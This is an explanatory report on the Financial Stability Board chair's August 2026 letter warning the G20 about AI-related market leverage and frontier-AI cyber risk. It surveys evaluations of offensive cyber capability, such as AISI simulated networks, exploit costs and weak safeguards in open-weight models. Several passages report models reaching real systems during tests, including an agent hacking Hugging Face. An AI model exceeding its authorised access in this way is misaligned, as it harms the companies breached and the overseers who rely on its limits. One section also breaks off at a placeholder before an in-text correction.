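# The Financial Stability Board's August 2026 warning to the G20 about frontier AI

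## The Financial Stability Board, the G20 and the basic terms

On 31 August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a forum of large economies. Bailey warned that the most capable AI models may change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks, and that high prices for AI-related investments, combined with growing use of borrowed money, could deepen a fall in markets. The letter is dated 28 August, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026), and came out on the first day of the ministers and governors' meeting in Asheville, North Carolina.

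The letter is not binding. Any influence it has comes from Bailey's position and from what the recipients can do in their own countries.

### What the FSB is and what it can do

Banks and investment funds operate across borders, but their supervisors' powers are mostly national. In 1999 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, founded the Financial Stability Forum so that treasuries, central banks and supervisors could work on this problem together. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, G20 leaders called for the Forum to have a wider membership, and in April 2009 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) replaced it, according to the FSB's *History of the FSB*.

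In its press release on the August letter, the Financial Stability Board (2026) counts members from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Some of its other pages count 25 because they include the European Union. The 24 are the G20's nineteen countries plus Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland. Each takes part through particular institutions, such as the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission for the United States. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the bodies that write international standards for banks, insurers and securities markets are also members. According to the Financial Stability Board's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, the secretariat has about 40 staff in Basel, Switzerland, most of them on loan from member institutions.

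Apart from the European Commission, whose remit is much wider, the FSB's national and regional members are all finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. These bodies know banks and markets well but generally do not regulate the companies that build AI models, which limits what the FSB can do about the AI half of Bailey's subject.

Under the Charter of the Financial Stability Board (2012), the Board assesses weaknesses in the global financial system, encourages authorities to share information, helps to develop standards and checks whether members meet their commitments. A committee under Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, monitors the weaknesses, and another under Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve works on supervision and regulation. The Plenary, which includes all members, issues formal recommendations. It decides by consensus, so a determined member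 can presumably delay or weaken a text.

Even an adopted recommendation has no legal force. By its own terms, the Charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and the Financial Stability Board's *Cyber Lexicon* (2023), a glossary of security terms, repeats in a notice at the front that FSB decisions "shall not be binding". The FSB cannot fine a bank or overrule a supervisor. Its advice takes effect only where national authorities put it into their own rules or supervision.

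The FSB relies instead on peer pressure. Its members have promised to apply international financial standards, to let the IMF and World Bank assess them every five years and to undergo peer reviews (Financial Stability Board, *Leading by example*). The Financial Stability Board (2010) hoped this would produce a "race to the top".

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (2025) reported that members had not fully carried out the reforms that the G20 agreed after the crisis, and that this left the system open to shocks. In a letter to G20 leaders that the FSB published the following month, Bailey gave the example of Basel III, the rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. Regulators settled the last part in December 2017. The US Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026) records that ministers and governors at Asheville were still exchanging updates on putting it into effect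 almost nine years later. Advice on AI could well take effect faster, since good practices cost banks far less than a capital rule. Even so, much has to happen after the FSB agrees on advice before banks change what they do.

### The G20 finance track

The G20 has no permanent staff. One country holds the presidency each year, sets the agenda and hosts the meetings. The United States took over for 2026 on 1 December 2025. Finance ministers and central bank governors hold their own meetings, known as the "finance track", alongside preparations for the leaders' summit. They compare views of the world economy, try to agree on a joint statement, and ask bodies such as the IMF and the FSB for analysis or proposals. Their statements are not legally binding, but ministers and governors can act on a warning at home, because finance ministers can propose laws and many central banks supervise commercial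 banks directly.

The US Treasury scheduled 2026 meetings in Washington on 16 April, in Asheville on 31 August and 1 September, and in Bangkok on 15 October, ahead of a leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December. Its *Secretary Bessent Announces 2026 G20 Finance Track Agenda* lists the American priorities: modernising financial regulation, imbalances in world trade and saving, government debt, digital assets, cross-border payments and fraud, and financial literacy. AI is not among them, so Bailey was asking ministers to give time to a subject the host had not made a priority.

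The FSB chair writes before these meetings because the FSB answers to the G20. Its Charter requires it to report regularly on its work to the ministers and governors and to their heads of government. Bailey's letter to the July 2025 meeting in Durban, South Africa, was typical. It set out priorities and came with three pieces of work, including a set of recommendations on borrowing by investment funds and other non-bank firms (Financial Stability Board, 2025). Further letters followed in October 2025 and April 2026.

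Many of the recipients run institutions that belong to the FSB, and their staff take part in its committees. Their officials could probably tell them most of what a letter like this contains. Such a letter is useful because it publicly draws ministers' attention to a subject just before they meet.

### Bailey's two offices

Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and, since 1 July 2025, chair of the FSB. The chair usually has a full-time job elsewhere, because the Plenary picks the chair from among its own representatives, for a three-year term that can be renewed once. Mario Draghi chaired the FSB while governor of the Bank of Italy, Mark Carney while governor of the Bank of England, and Klaas Knot while president of the Dutch central bank.

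Bailey wrote the August 2026 letter as FSB chair, so it is not a statement of Bank of England policy. Under the Charter, the chair's duty in carrying out the job is owed "entirely to the FSB and the FSB membership". The October 2025 letter (Financial Stability Board, 2025) is headed "The Chair" and gives an address in Basel. The Bank is one of three British members of the FSB, alongside the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority. It supervises British banks and can order them to fix their systems, a power the FSB chair lacks.

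Not every sentence of the letter is an agreed FSB position. Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026) quotes Bailey as writing that action on the safe release of AI models "should in my view be a priority". This reads as the chair's own judgment, whereas a recommendation would need the Plenary's consent.

### Financial stability, frontier AI, leverage and vulnerability

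Financial stability is the ability of the financial system to keep making payments, lending and trading through a shock. A system can be stable even if share prices fall and individual banks fail. In the November 2025 letter, Bailey called the supply of credit "a critical test". By that test, the system has remained stable if households and firms can still borrow after a severe shock.

Suppose a faulty software update shuts down one bank's app and card payments for a day. The bank pays compensation, and its customers use another card or cash. The outage is expensive for the bank but doesn't threaten anyone else. Now suppose that attackers caused the outage by altering account records, and that several other banks run the same software. Customers of those banks cannot tell whether their own balances are correct, so some of them withdraw their money. If enough people do this, a bank that was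 never attacked can fail, which makes the attack a threat to financial stability.

The UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious emergencies, includes a case of this kind. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, describes the scenario, in which an attack overwrites data in financial infrastructure. Repairs could take years, and a loss of trust in account balances could set off widespread withdrawals. The scenario is a worst case used for planning, not a forecast.

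The FSB's *Cyber Lexicon* defines cyber risk as the combination of how likely cyber incidents are and how much harm they do. AI could therefore raise the risk by making attacks more frequent, even if each attack did no more damage than before.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is Mythos, which the AI company Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 but did not make available to the public because of the risks. Euronews singles out its skill at cybersecurity and at writing code without help. A bank's fraud detector that only flags suspicious card payments is not frontier AI, however well it works. Because the definition is relative, the list of frontier models changes every few months. A model that drops off the list keeps its abilities, though, and may still be good enough for an attacker to use.

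Leverage is investing with borrowed money or derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) in a way that enlarges gains and losses relative to the investor's own money. For example, an investor with $100 might borrow another $100 for a year at 5% interest and buy $200 of shares. If the shares rise by 10%, the investor makes $20, pays $5 in interest and is up 15%. If they fall by 10%, the investor loses $20, still owes the $5 and is down 25%. Without the loan, the investor would have gained or lost 10%. The leveraged loss is larger than the leveraged gain because the investor pays interest either way, and a higher interest rate would widen the difference.

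Security engineers and financial regulators use "vulnerability" for different things, and the letter deals with both. Engineers mean a *software vulnerability*, a flaw in a computer system that an attacker can use, such as a mistake in a bank's login page that lets someone in without a password. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, quotes the US standards agency NIST in defining a vulnerability as a weakness "that is subject to exploitation or misuse". The usual remedy is a patch, a software update that removes the flaw.

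To a regulator, a *financial vulnerability* is a weakness in the financial system that makes a shock worse. The distinction between shocks and vulnerabilities is standard in the field. *Financial Stability Monitoring* (Covitz, Liang and Adrian, 2015) separates shocks, which are hard to prevent, from vulnerabilities, which amplify them. Its list of the main vulnerabilities includes leverage and maturity transformation, as when a fund makes five-year loans but lets its investors withdraw their money at any time. The fund runs smoothly in calm years, but if a scare leads many investors to withdraw at once, it cannot call in the loans fast enough to pay them. No patch exists for such a weakness, and regulators can only reduce it slowly, for example by limiting borrowing or by making funds hold more cash.

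The FSB monitors financial vulnerabilities. When it overhauled its surveillance framework in 2021, it chose to track the "accumulation of imbalances" rather than the particular events that might set off a crisis, according to Central Banking's *FSB relaunches global surveillance framework*. This is reasonable because nobody can list every possible trigger, but officials can measure how much investors have borrowed. Bailey's letter links financial and software vulnerabilities. An attacker who exploits a software vulnerability causes the shock, and financial vulnerabilities then help determine how far the damage spreads.

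### The economy in August 2026

Bailey wrote six months into a war. It began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and it choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, once the route for about a fifth of the world's oil shipments; on 1 September Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost $92 a barrel, Fortune (2026) reported. Dearer energy fed into prices generally. The IMF_PLACEHOLDER

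*Correction: the paragraph above breaks off at a stray placeholder. This version replaces the whole of that last subsection.*

### The economy in August 2026

Bailey wrote six months into a war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. The war sharply reduced traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil shipments. On 1 September Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost $92 a barrel, Fortune reported. Higher energy costs pushed up prices generally. In July the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) put world growth for the year at 3.0%, with demand for AI technology offsetting part of the damage from the war, and said the worldwide decline in inflation had stalled. The IMF also raised its 2026 inflation forecast to 4.7%, assuming that the strait would start to reopen in mid-July, according to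 The News' *IMF edges 2026 global growth forecast lower to 3pc*. Traffic was still restricted at the start of September, so that forecast was probably too optimistic by the time Bailey wrote. Borrowing costs had also risen. On 18 August the yield on 30-year US government bonds, roughly the interest rate the government pays on new 30-year borrowing, touched 5.34%, the highest since 2007, and the 10-year yield stood at 4.71%, up from 3.94% before the war, according to the Daily Observer's *US bond yields at peak since 2007 over inflation, deficit angst* (2026). InvestmentNews' *Global bond selloff drives borrowing costs to multi-decade highs* (2026) reported that yields also rose in Japan, Canada and much of Europe. Lenders use government bond yields to set rates on other loans, so companies building data centres and investors buying shares on credit both faced higher interest bills.

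## What the letter says and how it differs from earlier ones

Euronews reported that the letter went to its recipients on Friday 28 August. The FSB published it the following Monday, so they probably had it for a weekend before anyone else did.

### The letter in order

Bailey starts with the economy. *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), a summary on the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, reports him as writing that the financial system had held up through the war, but that energy costs were still adding to inflation, borrowing had become more expensive and several markets had turned volatile again.

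He then turns to financial vulnerabilities. Governments are issuing a lot of debt and for shorter terms, and some investors in these markets are using more borrowed money. A government that borrows for three months at a time has to find lenders four times a year, at whatever the market rate is then. Bailey also worries about private credit, the loans that funds and other non-banks make to companies outside public markets. These lenders have close ties to the rest of the financial system, some let their investors withdraw money faster than the loans come due, and outsiders can see little of what they hold. He adds that asset prices are "stretched", particularly for AI-related investments. All this leaves markets open to a "potentially disorderly correction", a rapid fall in prices made worse by forced selling and a lack of buyers.

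The next passage is about borrowing in the stock market, and Richter (2026) quotes it at length in *AI, Leverage out the Wazoo, Sky-High Asset Prices, Private Credit, Interconnectedness*. Bailey points to leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which promise a multiple of the daily return on an index or a share, and to momentum strategies, which buy whatever has been rising and sell whatever has been falling. He also points to hedge funds that trade shares with borrowed money. Some of those funds are also exposed to government debt, so losses on shares could spread to the bond market. Bailey writes that rising leverage is normal late in a financial cycle but makes falls steeper "when sentiment turns, as recent weeks have demonstrated". The last clause is one of the few places where he points to harm that has already happened.

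Bailey is worried about the amount of borrowing, but more worried that it comes on top of high prices in a market that a few companies dominate. He singles out "the increasing cross-investment" between AI companies and hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. These companies own stakes in, lend to or buy from one another, so trouble at one can spread to the others. Bailey therefore fears that "a large shock or combination of shocks" could set off several financial vulnerabilities at once.

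Bailey then writes that frontier AI has "further complicated" the picture. The models are becoming more autonomous and better at solving problems, and they show "threat capabilities". His most immediate concern for finance is cyber risk. He writes that frontier AI "may have the ability materially to alter" how fast, how widely and how cheaply attackers can work. This could damage confidence across the market, especially because so many financial firms depend on the same few critical third parties, such as cloud companies.

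An attack can also cross borders through those shared suppliers, so one country's weak defences endanger others. Bailey adds that differences between countries in law, cyber skills and ability to recover "may themselves become a source of vulnerability". He thinks many jurisdictions lack the protocols to manage how developers build and release advanced models, and he asks governments to take "appropriate steps" to support safe release worldwide. Neither the FSB's press release nor the press coverage specifies any of these steps.

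His requests to financial firms and their suppliers are more specific, and CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets* quotes them almost in full. He asks firms to get better at handling software vulnerabilities and recovering from attacks, and to prepare for disruption that hits several firms, or a supplier they share, at the same time. He also asks that they be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on machines with no software installed. A bank would need to do this if, for example, attackers had been in its network long enough to tamper with the operating systems as well as the data.

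Bailey tells firms and authorities to expect more software vulnerabilities and "a faster pace of patching". He also warns that quick patching can itself cause failures if testing and recovery procedures cannot keep up, as FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats* explains. Suppose a bank normally tests an update for two weeks, but attackers can exploit the flaw within a day. The bank must then either keep running a system it knows is unsafe or install an update it has barely tested. Bailey acknowledges that AI also offers "significant opportunities to strengthen cyber defence".

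The FSB commits itself to very little. It is looking at what it can do "within its mandate and expertise", according to its press release, which gives no deadline. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall)* reports that the work is meant to support "safe deployment of frontier models" in financial firms. That aim is much narrower than what Bailey asks of governments.

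### Facts, possibilities and requests

Bailey states as fact that government debt markets are fragile, valuations are stretched, and leverage in shares has grown. He is more careful about the consequences and doesn't predict a crash. He says that a correction "could spread across borders", that leverage "could amplify" it, and that a shock "could concurrently trigger" several weaknesses.

He doesn't predict a cyberattack either. All he states outright about AI is that frontier models are gaining autonomy and skill, that disruption can spread through shared technology, and that many jurisdictions are unprepared. He presents an effect on cyber risk only as a possibility, saying that models "may" have "the ability" to change it. Even if they do, someone would still have to use that ability against a bank and get past its defences.

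The claim about unprepared jurisdictions is firmer but hard to check. Bailey writes that "recent developments" made the problem clear to him, but none of the published quotations identifies the developments or the jurisdictions. The best-known candidate is an OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face, a technology company, during a security test. Fitzgerald (2026) points out in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* that Bailey did not address this incident directly. Martin also lists unauthorised activity by models in tests at Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, so Bailey may well have had several incidents in mind.

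Neither the press release nor the passages that journalists quoted give figures for the risks, such as how much investors have borrowed, how far prices might fall or how many attacks have used AI. That is unsurprising in a two-page letter to people with large staffs of economists, but it means the case for the warning has to come from other sources.

His requests also vary in strength. He presents the safe release of models as a priority only in his own view, but he says firms "will therefore need to" improve their defences. This stronger wording applies to companies that the FSB's members already supervise.

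### How AI moved up the FSB's list

In November 2024 the FSB published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a report mostly about how banks and funds use AI. One of the four weak points it identified was that criminals might use AI in cyberattacks. The others were that firms might depend on too few suppliers, that similar models might lead many investors to trade the same way, and that firms might rely on models or data they could not properly check.

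Bailey's headline priorities in his first letter as chair, in July 2025, were better surveillance, action on key risks to financial stability and a more effective FSB. AI was not among them. In October 2025 the FSB followed up its 2024 report with *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, which covered how authorities could track which firms use AI, what they use it for, and how far they rely on the same suppliers. It found that most authorities were still at an early stage of this monitoring.

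Bailey's letter of 8 October 2025 is closer in tone to the one from August 2026. He wrote that share prices had rebounded and "could now be at odds with" the economic and political outlook, which left markets open to a "disorderly adjustment" (Financial Stability Board). He said AI might amplify particular existing weaknesses in the system, and referred readers to the 2024 report.

For a while after that, the FSB focused on other subjects. In its summary of Bailey's November 2025 letter to G20 leaders, the FSB (2025) highlights non-bank lending, slow cross-border payments and digital assets. *Promoting global financial stability* (2026), the FSB's annual report for 2025, has no chapter or box devoted to AI, though it has one on commercial property.

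The August letter's warning about a combination of shocks was at least four months old. The letter for the April 2026 meeting was mainly about the war, along with government bonds, valuations and private credit. In it, Bailey warned that volatile markets, combined with existing weaknesses such as leverage outside the banks, could lead to several shocks at once (FSB, 2026). The FSB's Plenary raised a similar concern in June.

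The concern about frontier AI seems to date from the same spring. In April, the month Anthropic unveiled Mythos, Bailey said at Columbia University that the company might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". That language was much more dramatic than anything he later wrote in the letter. FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks* reports both the remark and a plan for Anthropic to brief the FSB.

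Bailey signed the August letter as chair of the FSB, but he is also governor of the Bank of England, and at least some of the letter's language came from the Bank. The Bank's July Financial Stability Report had already used what became the letter's central phrase when it raised the possibility that frontier AI would change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, as the regulatory news site FIN noted. Two days after the Bank's press conference on that report, Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank took a keen interest in the subject.

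### What was new in August

Many of the letter's warnings are older than the coverage suggests. In October 2025 Bailey warned of a disorderly market fall, and in April 2026 he warned of several shocks at once. The FSB had been worried about dependence on a few technology suppliers since at least 2024.

In October 2025 Bailey treated AI as an amplifier of other problems, but the August 2026 letter links it to both shocks and financial vulnerabilities. A cyberattack that uses frontier AI would be a shock, while expensive AI shares, and the borrowing and cross-investment around them, are financial vulnerabilities.

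Richter links Bailey's two warnings. He argues that confidence is all that keeps asset prices so high, so a cyberattack that destroyed confidence could trigger the correction Bailey fears. This is plausible, but the link is Richter's own. In the published quotations, Bailey comes closest to it in a general remark about a combination of shocks. Either warning could also be right without the other, since AI shares could collapse without a cyberattack, and a serious attack could come when shares are cheap.

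The request about releasing models also appears to be new. The FSB's 2024 and 2025 reports covered financial firms that use AI and the authorities that supervise them. In August Bailey asked governments to deal with the companies that build the models, which finance ministries and central banks do not usually do. He presumably asked finance ministers because they sit in cabinets and can take the request to the colleagues responsible.

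On markets, the August letter mostly adds detail. Bailey wrote in April about concentrated leverage among non-bank firms in general, and by August he was writing about leveraged ETFs, momentum trading and the ties between AI companies and hyperscalers.

Other authorities had already warned about cyber risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* cites guidance from British financial authorities in May and a warning in June from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Bailey brought the subject to the G20's finance ministers. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that his October 2026 letter again included AI among the risks.

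### How the press reported it

Several headlines made stronger claims than Bailey did. Central Banking ran *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*, although its article describes two separate risks and notes that the focus on AI was a departure from his previous two letters. Scottish Financial News ran *Andrew Bailey warns AI bubble could trigger global market crash*. Neither "crash" nor "bubble" appears in the passages that the press quoted. More importantly, both headlines make AI the cause of the collapse. Bailey argues that AI investments are one of several weak points in markets, and that something else, such as a jump in oil prices or a sell-off in government bonds, could start the fall.

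Scottish Financial News also says Bailey warned that investors could lose trillions of dollars overnight. No published quotation from the letter supports this. City AM mentions losses of trillions too, but as its own explanation of what a slump might do. CIR Magazine opens by saying Bailey believes AI could trigger a global economic downturn, which also goes beyond the text it quotes.

City AM quotes Bailey as calling the possible effect of frontier AI on cyber risk "the most immediate concern" for the financial system. This directly follows a sentence about the growing abilities of frontier models, so it more naturally means that cyberattacks are the most immediate of the dangers these models might pose to finance. Taken alone, it could mean that AI-driven cyber risk comes ahead of every other danger to finance. Investment Executive's *FSB warns of frontier AI threat* turned it into the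 claim that frontier AI is the most urgent threat to the global financial system. A Reuters report, which ran as The Express Tribune's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026), overstated it similarly in its headline.

On that reading, Bailey does not rank AI above government debt or private credit. "Immediate" also refers to timing, and an imminent danger isn't necessarily the largest. The headline closest to what Bailey wrote is Roland's (2026), *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*.

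## How AI changes the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks

Bailey wrote that frontier AI may alter the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk. All three can be measured at least roughly, and AI companies and the British government published many such measurements in 2026. Most came from tests, and only a few came from real attacks.

### What the three words mean

Speed here refers to the time between finding a software vulnerability and using it. To use one, an attacker needs an *exploit*, a program or procedure that turns the flaw into access or damage. People can take days or weeks to write a sophisticated exploit, but researchers have got even older AI models to do it in hours, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, warned that the time from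 discovery to use had already fallen to days and could shrink to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure*.

Suppose a bank takes 30 days to install a patch after the software's maker announces a flaw, and attackers, starting the same day, take 20 days to build an exploit. They then have 10 days to use it. If AI lets them build the exploit in one day, they have 29 days, though the bank is no slower. Patching faster cannot protect the bank from a *zero-day*, a flaw that attackers find before the software's maker does, because no patch exists yet.

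Scale is the number of targets an attacker can work on at once. A criminal group with five skilled hackers can attack only a few companies at a time, and training a sixth takes years. A group that uses AI can run another copy of the model whenever it can pay for the computing. It may also need fewer skilled people. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, concludes that frontier models reduce the expertise, time and resources that sophisticated attacks require.

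Economics means the cost of each attempt. The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* reads Bailey's argument as mainly about this. For an attacker who wants money, an attempt pays on average if

*chance of success × gain > cost*

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of stealing $1 million, so the average gain is $10,000 per attempt before costs. If each attempt costs $20,000, the attacker loses $10,000 on average. If the cost falls to $2,000, the attacker makes an average profit of $8,000 without being any more skilled or facing weaker defences at the bank.

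Cheaper attempts also put smaller victims at risk. If an attempt costs $20,000 and has a 1% chance of success, it is worthwhile only if the attacker stands to gain more than $2 million. At $2,000, the threshold falls to $200,000, which makes small banks and many of their suppliers worth attacking.

The formula leaves out that criminals also have to launder the money and may go to prison. It also leaves out governments that want secrets or disruption and may be willing to attack at a loss. For them, lower costs therefore mainly mean more attacks from the same budget.

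Lower costs also make it easier to attack at scale. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts would cost $2 million at the old price and $200,000 at the new one. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If a hundred banks run the same software, all of them may be vulnerable to a given exploit, or none may be.

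### Anthropic's tests of Mythos

Anthropic published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox web browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos did so 181 times. Firefox's developers had already fixed these flaws, and the test used an imitation of one part of the browser without some of its usual protections. The result therefore shows a very large improvement in skill, but it doesn't mean that Mythos had 181 ways into a real user's computer.

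A broader test covered about 1,000 open-source projects. The researchers ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points and graded the worst failure it could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher. Mythos reached the fifth level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

Carlini and colleagues also reported that a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. The runs revealed a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. The cost of the whole search is therefore a better guide to what an attacker would pay.

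Mythos also built two advanced exploits from flaws that were already public. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day; the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Carlini and colleagues write that such work has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. These sums cover only the exploit. A thief would still have to get into a particular bank, avoid notice and turn the access into money, so the $2,000 in the illustration above is not an estimate of the cost of robbing a bank.

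Anthropic later tested how quickly Mythos could exploit newly disclosed flaws, including some in Firefox. It could produce working exploits in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). This is the same change as in the patching illustration, though a test doesn't include everything that would slow down a real attacker.

The evidence that AI reduces the need for expertise is more anecdotal. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

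Anthropic was testing its own product, and outsiders could check little of this at the time because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and therefore secret. But Anthropic's outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of them they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model. Anthropic also published digital fingerprints of some undisclosed findings so that it can later prove it had them in April.

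Some sceptics still thought that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5, a model from the rival company OpenAI, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is a fair objection to the idea that Mythos was unique, but it offers banks little reassurance, because it means that at least two companies had built a model with these skills.

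### The British government's tests

The best outside check comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level exercises, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. Each exercise tests a single skill, whereas a real attack on a company may involve dozens of steps across many machines.

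AISI therefore also built simulated company networks, known as *cyber ranges*. One of them, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April Mythos became the first model to take over the whole network. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI went on to test newer models and build harder networks:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
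|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The first two networks are easier to attack than a real one. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, no security staff try to stop it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

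Zero Energy partly answers that. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that it has stronger security controls and that AISI did not deliberately plant a route through it. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, also solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that, once again, no security team was watching. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so the public could not simply repeat the test. Even with these caveats, the change since April is striking. The NCSC, which had advised AISI on the harder networks, responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*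 (2026).

Results on real products are more mixed than the perfect score on one simulated network. The security company Irregular gives models objectives to achieve on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed, some of them in widely used software. Successful runs were also substantially cheaper. But most of the medium and hard challenges went unsolved by both models, and neither solved any in the top category.

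AISI has also tried to measure how fast these abilities are growing. It estimated how long a human expert would need for each of a set of short, self-contained tasks, timing real experts on more than a third of them. It then calculated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That raises the yearly increase from slightly less than threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

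The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, so the exercises had become too easy to measure the rate properly. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by the research firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts, put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that the rapid growth is real.

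Attackers can also get further with the same model by paying for more computing. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time it multiplied the computing budget by a given factor, the models advanced by roughly the same amount, and it saw no point at which more computing stopped helping.

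The cost of an attempted attack varies widely between models. A full-length attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, so their developers cannot cut off a criminal who misuses them. AISI also found that the two models' built-in safety measures were largely ineffective.

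A $1.19 attempt saves no money if it always fails. But AISI also compared costs on individual tasks that both models in a pair solved reliably. On those, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. That saving is larger than the tenfold one in the illustration above, although the tasks were easier than breaking into a bank.

Open-weight models still lag behind the best closed ones. AISI measured the gap at six to ten months in 2025 and has since found a smaller one. It cautions that these findings don't show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5. If they do, criminals will get those abilities at a much lower price and without the safeguards.

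### Attacks on real systems

Some tests have affected real companies. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction) hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI then built a new safety test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during evaluations that summer, Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. These cases are evidence that models can get into real networks as well as simulated ones, but they don't show how often criminals use AI.

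On 24 November the NCSC, which hears from organisations that have suffered attacks, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used AI agents built on software meant for security testing. One of these tools was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

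The NCSC's description fits Bailey's three words. The NCSC found that attackers with these tools work faster and search more exhaustively than people without them, and can operate cheaply at scale. It said the cost is low largely because attackers can combine freely available attack software with open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

But the NCSC also found that the attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses, and that their tools let them do nothing a typical attacker couldn't do without them. The attacks are "noisy", meaning easy for defenders to detect, though the agency warned that this may change. It thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Martin's account doesn't give the number of attacks or name any bank among the victims.

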